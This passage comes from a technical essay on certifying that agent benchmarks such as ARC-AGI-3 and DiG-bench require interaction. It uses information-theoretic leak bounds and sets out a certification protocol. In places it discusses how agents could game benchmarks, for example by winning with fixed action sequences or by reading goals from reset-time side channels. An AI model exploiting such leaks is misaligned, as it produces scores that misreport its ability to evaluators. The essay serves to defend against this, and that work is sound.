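for the level. Later levels count for more, and the score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In the foundation's five-level example, the first level is worth 1/15 of the game. Liew's own agent solved four games out of 25 and reports a score of 0.2116, which amounts to 1.3225 per game. Four complete games would earn at most 0.16 under the official rules, and four tutorial levels about 0.01.

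Even if all the wins are genuine, any solvable game that always responds the same way to the same actions can be won with some fixed sequence, which is why the foundation's replay program works. That does no harm unless a newcomer can tell which sequence to use, for example because it is so simple that trying the options in order finds it. The ten one-press games would have this flaw, because pressing everything once takes only a handful of actions. The games won by repeating an action are a weaker case. Liew's list includes different keys, and clicks on two different cells out of 4,096, repeated up to 200 times, so a newcomer trying those options in order would use far more actions than a person. The score squares the ratio of the human action count to the newcomer's, so taking ten times as many actions earns 1%. In official tests the foundation also stops a model at five times the human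 median for the level.

Liew limits his criticism to the public games and calls the private ones the genuine test. The foundation had taken much the same position a month earlier, describing the public set as easier and fit only for demonstration. His critique is therefore a warning about results on public games, and a good reason to add repeated single actions to the random-play checks.

### Why a high score isn't evidence of a leak

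When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the program that passes frames to the model and returns its actions to the game. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

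A leak could produce scores like these, but so could an agent that experiments efficiently and draws the right conclusions. Astra's two results suggest the second explanation for at least part of the score. Both harnesses presented the same games, so differences in the first frames can't explain the 37-point gap. Better access to Astra's own history plausibly can, and that history would be much less useful to an agent that had read the rules off the first frame. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a similar gap on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 in a simple harness and 100 in one that people had refined. This is weaker evidence, because those people may have built in what they knew about the games.

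Training can also let a model infer more from the same frame. The foundation suspects that frontier models have seen a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, because one model used the correct code numbers for colours that its prompt hadn't explained. A model trained on thousands of similar games might guess a new game's rule from the first frame. Its score would rise because it could use more of the information in that frame, even though I(θ;o0) would stay the same.

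### DiG-bench and the value of being told the rules

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) built *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 text games that they say demand more experimentation than ARC-AGI-3. Each observation is a short string, often a single line, and the player has to discover both the rules and what completes a level. In one game, for example, one rule is that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a creative mode, a sandbox where experiments don't count towards the level's step limit. It usually starts from a different state than the level, so a player can't work out a solution there and copy it.

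They also ran at least half of the experiment that ARC-AGI-3 lacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games under normal conditions. Given a short description of the rules and the win condition, with no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using creative mode.

If the opening text had revealed the rules in a form Gemini could use, the description would have added little. In 51 games it made the difference between losing and winning. This is good evidence that the first observation hides most of these tasks from this model, and that the games aren't hard merely because they need long plans. (Most models played each game only once, so the exact count could shift.)

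However, this doesn't measure the gain from interaction, because Gemini didn't have to commit to a plan after the first observation. Some of its 18 wins may have needed no discovery. The same goes for Claude Opus 5, which won 50 games. It may be better than Gemini at experimenting or at guessing the rules from the opening string.

Besides the string, a model's first turn contains its legal actions, the number of steps remaining and a short description of the task. According to the prompt template, this description gives the objective and any special actions but not the rules. Battleday and colleagues print the template but not the 70 descriptions, and even one phrase about the objective could reveal a lot. Some games also use ordinary words whose meanings matter, which ARC-AGI-3 forbids. Even a short observation could identify the game, since distinguishing among 70 games takes only 6.1 bits.

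The evidence that DiG-bench demands more experimentation than ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Gemini completed every level of all five, compared with 18 of the 70 games in their own DiG-bench. They suggest that the original ARC-AGI-3 games are hard partly because the player has to perceive the grid. But describing a grid in a short string requires choosing which objects to mention, and the player can learn from that choice which objects matter. The rewritten games may have been easier because their first observations revealed more about the task.

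The step counts don't distinguish the two benchmarks either. People took 47 steps per level on the rewritten games and 49 on DiG-bench. But the DiG-bench figure covers only levels that Gemini also beat, so it leaves out the hardest ones, where any extra experimentation would show.

The two benchmarks also score exploration differently. DiG-bench doesn't penalise extra steps within the limit, so that players can run experiments that lead away from the goal. This leaves it more vulnerable to agents that simply try the options in a fixed order, especially in creative mode. ARC-AGI-3 penalises the extra steps this takes, but it penalises steps spent on careful experiments just as much.

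## How can a designer certify that interaction is required?

Dark Room is simple enough that a designer can prove on paper that its first observation reveals nothing about the task's identity. A benchmark with rendered images, varied objects and a filter for bad levels needs a longer argument. A certificate here means an argument that the gain from interaction is at least some positive number of points.

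In most environments, nobody can compute the best adaptive return or the best first-frame return exactly. A designer can still certify that interaction is required by showing that a lower bound on the best adaptive return exceeds an upper bound on the best first-frame return. Running any adaptive policy gives the lower bound. The upper bound has to come from knowledge of how the environment works. Testing policies or training a classifier can't supply it, because there may be a better policy or classifier that nobody has tried.

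Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, use this logic to compare robot sensors. They prove an upper bound on the reward that any policy can achieve with a given sensor, such as a sparse depth sensor. If a policy with a dense depth sensor exceeds that bound, the dense sensor is better for the task, because no policy using the sparse one can match it. In a benchmark, the first observation corresponds to the sparse sensor and the whole history to the dense one.

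*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines agentic tasks as those where an interactive policy beats any function that answers in a single forward pass (one run of the network) by more than a threshold δ. This is close to requiring a gain from interaction above δ. But a model limited to a single pass may also lose because it can't do enough computation, even when new observations wouldn't help, whereas a first-frame policy has no limit on computation.

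### Keeping the task out of the first observation

Let u stand for everything the generator draws apart from θ, such as the layout, the colours and the starting position. The first observation is some function of θ and u. It carries no information about θ if two conditions hold:

- The same u gives the same first observation under every task.
- The generator draws θ independently of u.

The simplest way to meet both is to build the scene with code that never receives θ. The generator uses one seed to build the scene and another to draw θ, and whoever runs it chooses the two seeds independently. If both used the same seed, an agent that can run the generator could work out the task from the scene.

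If the scene-building code does need θ, the designer can run a rendering test. For each of many values of u, they produce the first observation under every θ and compare the results byte by byte. The comparison has to include everything the agent receives, such as text and the list of legal actions. The test will catch cues that no person would see, such as a heavier box resting slightly lower on a soft surface because the simulator let objects settle before the first frame.

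The test requires controlling the random draws. If all parts of the generator share one random number stream, and θ affects how many numbers the generator uses, every later draw changes with θ and the frames may differ for a harmless reason. Each part should therefore have its own stream. Some graphics hardware also renders identical inputs slightly differently, so the designer should first render the same θ twice to check for this.

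Passing the test on a sample of scenes isn't a proof for all of them, but it does give an upper bound. Suppose the first observation depends on θ for a fraction ε of all values of u. For the rest, it reveals nothing about θ, so

I(θ;o0) ≤ ε · H(θ).

If 10,000 random values of u produce no mismatch, ε is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. With four equally likely buttons, the leak is then at most 0.0006 bits. The keyed hash hidden in the image noise defeats every practical classifier, but it would fail this test on the first comparison because it changes with θ.

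A generator can fail the test without leaking anything about θ. Suppose it draws an offset uniformly from 0 to 3 and lights the lamp over the button that many places to the right of θ, wrapping around after the last button. For any fixed offset, the lit button changes with θ, so the generator fails the test. But the lamp is equally likely to light over each button whatever θ is, which makes it the useless lamp with q = 0.25. In this case, the designer has to compare the distributions of frames for different values of θ instead of individual frames.

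In a small environment, the designer can calculate p(θ|o0) exactly by listing every combination of θ and u with its probability and grouping the combinations by first observation. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators that do this kind of calculation before every step of an episode. The simulator lists all possible values of the hidden target and keeps those consistent with every observation so far. In one of the paper's puzzles, an object is under one of four cups. Once the agent has lifted two cups without finding it, each of the other two has a probability of 1/2. The same calculation before the first lift gives H(θ|o0).

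### How discarding levels creates a leak

A generator can draw θ and u independently and still end up with a link between them. Suppose it hides a goal in a random corner of a four-cornered room and blocks a random corner with a visible wall. If the wall blocks the goal, nobody can solve the level, so the generator discards it and draws another, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

The rendering test passes, because the wall looks the same whichever corner holds the goal. But an agent that knows how the benchmark works can rule out the blocked corner. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of goal and wall, the generator discards 4, and each wall position now goes with only three goals. So H(θ|o0) is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and

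I(θ;o0) = 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.415 bits.

The lamp that never lights over the rewarded button leaks the same amount of information, and in the button game it raises the best first-frame return from 5 to 6.7 points.

There is a simple limit on how much a filter can leak. Suppose θ and u are independent before filtering, the first observation depends only on u, and the filter keeps a fraction α of levels. Then

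I(θ;o0) ≤ log₂(1/α) bits.

A filter that keeps a fraction α of levels multiplies the probability of any combination by at most 1/α, so the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original, independent one is at most log₂(1/α) bits. The mutual information can't exceed that divergence. In the corner room, α is 3/4 and the limit is 0.415 bits, which is exactly the true leak. The limit is 0.0145 bits for a filter that keeps 99% of levels and almost 10 bits for one that keeps one level in a thousand.

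*EnactToM* (2026) describes a benchmark in which simulated agents have to infer what their partners know. In early versions, one agent sometimes idled for the whole episode while the other finished the task alone. The generator now rejects any task whose intended solution still works without one of the agents. This is a sensible test of whether every agent is necessary, but if only certain combinations of visible rooms and hidden information pass it, the hidden information could become partly predictable from the rooms.

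Redrawing only the wall, or only the goal, doesn't fix the corner room, because the same 12 combinations remain. The designer could keep the unsolvable levels and accept that every policy fails a quarter of all levels. Or they could use a scene only if every task is solvable in it. No wall that blocks a corner passes that check, so the room would need walls with a gap.

### From bits to points

An upper bound in bits becomes useful once it limits the return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and R. A blind policy picks the course of action with the best average return under the prior p(θ). A first-frame policy picks the best one under p(θ|o0). The link between them takes three steps:

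1. For any fixed course of action, replacing p(θ) with p(θ|o0) changes the average return by at most R times the total variation distance between the two distributions.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of p(θ|o0) from p(θ) in nats.
3. The average of this divergence over all first observations is I(θ;o0), and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

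Together they give

best first-frame return ≤ best blind return + R · √(I(θ;o0)/2), with I in nats.

(If the scene itself affects the return, the blind return here is the most a policy could earn if the environment redrew θ after showing the scene.)

For the lamp with q = 0.7, I(θ;o0) is 0.643 bits, or 0.446 nats, so the upper bound is 5 + 20 × √0.223 ≈ 14.4 points. The true value is 14. The best adaptive policy earns 19.4 points, so interaction adds at least about 5.0 points, and the actual gain is 5.4.

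The bound on the gain in return grows with the square root of the leaked information, so a small leak can raise the return more than its size in bits suggests. For example, a lamp that is right 30% of the time carries only 0.009 bits, but it raises the best first-frame return from 5 to 6, a gain of 1 where the bound allows 1.1. A designer who reports a leak of less than a hundredth of a bit should also report how much it could raise the return.

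When the bound on leakage comes from the rendering test alone, a more direct argument gives a tighter limit on how much the first frame can improve the score. The frame can help only in the fraction ε of scenes where it depends on the task, so it adds at most εR points. For ε = 0.03%, this limit is 0.006 points, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives 0.29.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, proved a bound of the same form for privacy. For any bounded cost function, it limits how much an analyst can learn about someone's private data from the data that person releases. Its constant is at least twice as large, so for the lamp with q = 0.7 it gives a ceiling of 23.9 points, which is above the maximum possible score of 20.

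The ceiling of Majumdar and colleagues is tighter. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let b be the best blind return. No policy that relies on a single observation can earn more than the largest p for which

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ I(θ;o0).

Their theorem covers a single decision, but a first-frame policy chooses all 20 presses together, so they can be treated as one decision. With b = 0.25 and 0.446 nats of mutual information, the ceiling is 0.7, or exactly 14 points. The ceiling is almost the same for the mostly dark lamp, which carries the same information but allows only 9.8 points. No bound that depends only on mutual information can distinguish the two lamps.

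### How security researchers measure leaks

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret. The secret corresponds to θ and the output to o0.

In 2009, Geoffrey Smith argued that mutual information is the wrong measure of leakage if an attacker has only one guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats his main example, in which the secret is a number of 80 random bits. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints the first 11 bits. The mutual information between the secret and the output is about 10.2 bits for the first program and 11 bits for the second. But an attacker who sees the output can guess the secret at least one time in eight with the first program, and one time in 2⁶⁹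 with the second.

Smith proposed min-entropy leakage instead, which is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. It is log₂(0.7/0.25) ≈ 1.49 bits for the lamp with q = 0.7 and log₂(0.49/0.25) ≈ 0.97 bits for the mostly dark lamp.

The measure also extends from guesses to points. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, use a gain function, which assigns a payoff to each guess about each secret. If the guess is a course of action and the payoff is its return, the attacker's best expected payoff is the best blind return without the output and the best first-frame return with it. The difference, which they call additive leakage, is the number of points that the first frame is worth. They also cite a theorem that holds for every prior and every gain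 function without negative payoffs:

best first-frame return ≤ best blind return × S, where S = Σ max p(o0|θ).

The maximum is over all tasks, and the sum is over all possible first observations. Issa and colleagues arrive at the same quantity by asking how much an output can help an attacker guess anything that depends on the secret. They call log₂ S the maximal leakage and prove that it is never smaller than the mutual information.

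| Lamp | S | Ceiling from S, points | Ceiling from Pinsker, points | Best first-frame return, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0 | 1.33 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Dark in 68% of episodes, otherwise right | 1.96 | 9.8 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| q = 0.7 | 2.8 | 14 | 14.4 | 14 |
| q = 1 | 4 | 20 | 21.7 (no limit) | 20 |

The ceiling from S is exact for every lamp because the four tasks are equally likely and each rewards a different button. But the ceiling is useless if θ includes the 1,024 wallpapers, because S is then 1,024 even though the wallpaper doesn't affect the return. The designer can avoid this by including in θ only what affects the return. With only the button in θ, S falls to 1.

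Calculating S requires p(o0|θ) for every possible first observation. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate S grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs (here, first observations), which rules out estimating S from samples when the observations are images.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates a leak from samples by training classifiers to guess the secret. For some types of classifier, the error rate is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible rate as the data grows. On a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar example, needed 333 examples to get close to the true value. Counting how often each output occurred with each secret needed 35,016.

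They then built a system in which each output identifies the secret, but neighbouring outputs belong to different secrets. On this system, counting needed fewer examples than nearest neighbours, and for some sample sizes a version of the nearest-neighbour method did worse than random guessing.

This illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods, including random guessing, perform equally well on unseen outputs when averaged over all possible distributions. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that no estimator is guaranteed to be accurate on a finite sample, so they recommend running several and choosing the one that converges fastest. A benchmark designer might do better to choose the one that best predicts the task on new frames, because every classifier's true accuracy is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy.

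*Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) extends the approach to any gain function, so a designer could use it to estimate the highest return, in points, that an agent could get by seeing only the first frame.

### Upper bounds that need a model of the frame

*CLUB* (2020) offers an upper bound on mutual information that looks easy to estimate:

I(θ;o0) ≤ average of log p(o0|θ) over matching pairs − average of log p(o0|θ) over mismatched pairs.

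A matching pair is a task and a frame it produced, while a mismatched pair is a frame and a task drawn independently of it. For the lamp with q = 0.7, the bound is 1.26 bits, about twice the true value. For q = 0 and q = 1 it is infinite, because some mismatched pairs contain a frame that the task never produces. An older bound averages the KL divergence of p(o0|θ) from any reference distribution over frames. If the reference lights each lamp a quarter of the time, this bound equals the true value for q = 0.7, which is 0.643 bits.

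Both bounds assume that p(o0|θ) is known, which is realistic if, for example, the first observation is a short list of sensor readings with noise that the designer added. If there are only a few tasks, the designer can average p(o0|θ) over them to get p(o0) and calculate the information directly, so the bounds are mainly useful when θ has too many values for that.

A designer who doesn't know p(o0|θ) might train a network to approximate it, but with an approximation, CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the leak. If the network misses the cue, it gives each frame the same probability under every task. The two averages in CLUB are then equal, and the estimate is zero however large the leak is.

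### A protocol

Take the button game with no lamp, set in rooms with random furniture. The generator discards the 1% of levels in which furniture blocks the rewarded button, and it treats the four buttons alike. A designer could certify this benchmark as follows:

1. State the claim. Write down θ and its distribution, everything the agent receives before its first action, the episode length, and whether scoring uses new levels. Report H(θ), here 2 bits.
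2. Look for a leak with a first-frame classifier. Report its estimate and interval. A clearly positive result shows that something needs fixing or at least accounting for, and any later upper bound below it must contain a mistake.
3. Run the rendering test on scenes from levels that the generator keeps. Report the number of scenes and mismatches. With 10,000 scenes and no mismatches, the limit is 0.0006 bits.
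4. Report the share of levels that survive all the filters. Keeping 99% adds at most 0.0145 bits, for a total of 0.0151 bits.
5. Prove an upper bound on the best blind return and report the argument. Any press has a 1 in 4 chance of hitting the rewarded button, so no blind policy can average more than 5 points.
6. Convert the leak into points. Pinsker's inequality gives a first-frame ceiling of 6.4 points.
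7. Run an adaptive policy that has no access to θ. Report its average return with an interval. Trying the buttons in turn and staying on the one that pays earns about 18.5 points, with a margin of 0.07 after 1,000 episodes.
8. Subtract the ceiling from the lower end of that interval. The certified gain from interaction is 12.0 points.

If the result of step 8 is zero or negative, the designer has not shown whether interaction is required, because the ceiling may be loose or the adaptive policy may be poor.

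Step 5 is likely to be the hardest in practice. Searching for good blind policies gives only a lower bound on the best one's success rate. Counting sometimes gives the upper bound that certification needs. If the task is to find a random four-digit code in 20 attempts, a fixed list of attempts covers at most 20 of the 10,000 codes, so it can succeed in no more than 0.2% of episodes. For a long puzzle game with many ways to win, there may be no such argument.

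For step 7, a small environment allows an exact answer, because backward induction can compute the best finite strategy. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* treats the corresponding security problem, in which an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. In larger environments, a hand-written solver may give a better lower bound than a trained model on how much an agent can earn by interacting. Sin and colleagues found that on their HiddenGames benchmark, untuned vision-language models gave 64% to 97% of their answers before the evidence was sufficient. Such models' scores would greatly understate what an agent can earn.

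Their exact posterior also helps score agents on a certified benchmark, because it separates answers that the evidence supports from lucky guesses. A certified gain shows only that later observations matter. An agent may still identify the task from a later frame without deliberate inference, as the work on predictive headroom and memory showed.

### Repairing a leak

One remedy is to give different tasks the same initial scene. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) introduces HiddenCoop, a benchmark of 74 task pairs for simulated agents. The two tasks in a pair have the same initial scene, goals and starting positions, but in one of them certain objects require cooperation. An agent can find out whether an object requires cooperation only by validly interacting with it or receiving a message from its partner. If the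 two versions are equally common, the agent still has one full bit of uncertainty about which version it is in after the first frame. LIBERO-Goal similarly uses one tabletop scene for ten goals, but its instruction names the goal.

Masking removes the revealing part of the observation. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) presents Incognita, which converts the tasks of an existing benchmark so that the agent no longer receives the full specification. The agent starts with a list of participants and one opening line from a simulated customer, who gives further facts one at a time and only when asked. The designer still needs to check the opening line for leaks, because it is part of o0. The mask itself can also leak information. For example, a grey box drawn over the goal still shows where the goal is, so the mask should cover the same area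 in every task.

Withholding information also achieves little if the agent can guess it. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) describes a workplace benchmark whose initial prompt leaves out essential clues such as passwords and manuals. It concludes that an agent can't complete a task by following the starting instructions alone. This conclusion is plausible but depends on the missing clues being unpredictable. If every office used the same password, an agent could learn it in training and skip the search.

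Resampling θ stops a familiar scene from predicting it. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents study simulated physical systems whose hidden parameters change with every instance and appear only in instrument measurements that the agent has to set up. The safest order is to fix the scene, apply all the filters, and then draw θ last, from the same distribution for every scene.

Resampling and shared scenes leave the observation intact, but they work only in scenes where every task is possible. Masking doesn't require such scenes, but it may remove information the agent needs for another purpose, such as where to put its gripper.

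### Natural cues and the limits of a certificate

Real tasks are full of cues. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen can guess which drawer holds the spoons, and guessing well is a useful skill. Someone might object that a benchmark without such cues is artificial, and that training on it could teach agents to ignore what things look like.

This is a good argument against demanding zero leakage, but certification requires only a positive gain. The lamp with q = 0.7 reveals about a third of the task's identity, but the certified gain is still 5.0 points. The designer of a kitchen benchmark could leave the cues in place and report how much they help the agent.

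Proving an upper bound is harder with real kitchens because there is no generator to inspect, but an experimenter can still do it by controlling the order of events. If they record the first image and then roll a die to decide which of several identical boxes gets the weight, the image can't contain any information about the choice. This works for hidden weights, but not for a goal that has to be visible from the start.

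Removing cues may also change what the benchmark measures. Incognita addresses this by keeping the original success criterion and changing only how the agent gets what it needs. That makes scores easier to compare, but real customers may still behave differently from the simulated one, who volunteers almost nothing. Releasing versions with and without the cues would let others see how much each agent relies on them.

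A certificate also applies only to the stated distribution of tasks. If the same button is rewarded in 90% of episodes, a blind policy that always presses it scores an average of 18 out of 20 points, so interaction can add at most 2 points, even if the first frame reveals nothing. Publishing a fixed set of levels also changes the distribution, because agents can memorise them. The certificate then covers only levels that are new to the agent.

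Finally, the certification covers only the observations the designer listed. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on encrypted remote logins in which keystroke timing alone reduced the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. A benchmark could similarly leak information about the goal through its reset time if its generator checks that the agent can reach the goal and the check takes longer for distant goals. An agent that receives only images couldn't measure this delay, but a language model that can run code could. For such agents, the designer has to compare both frames and reset times across tasks.
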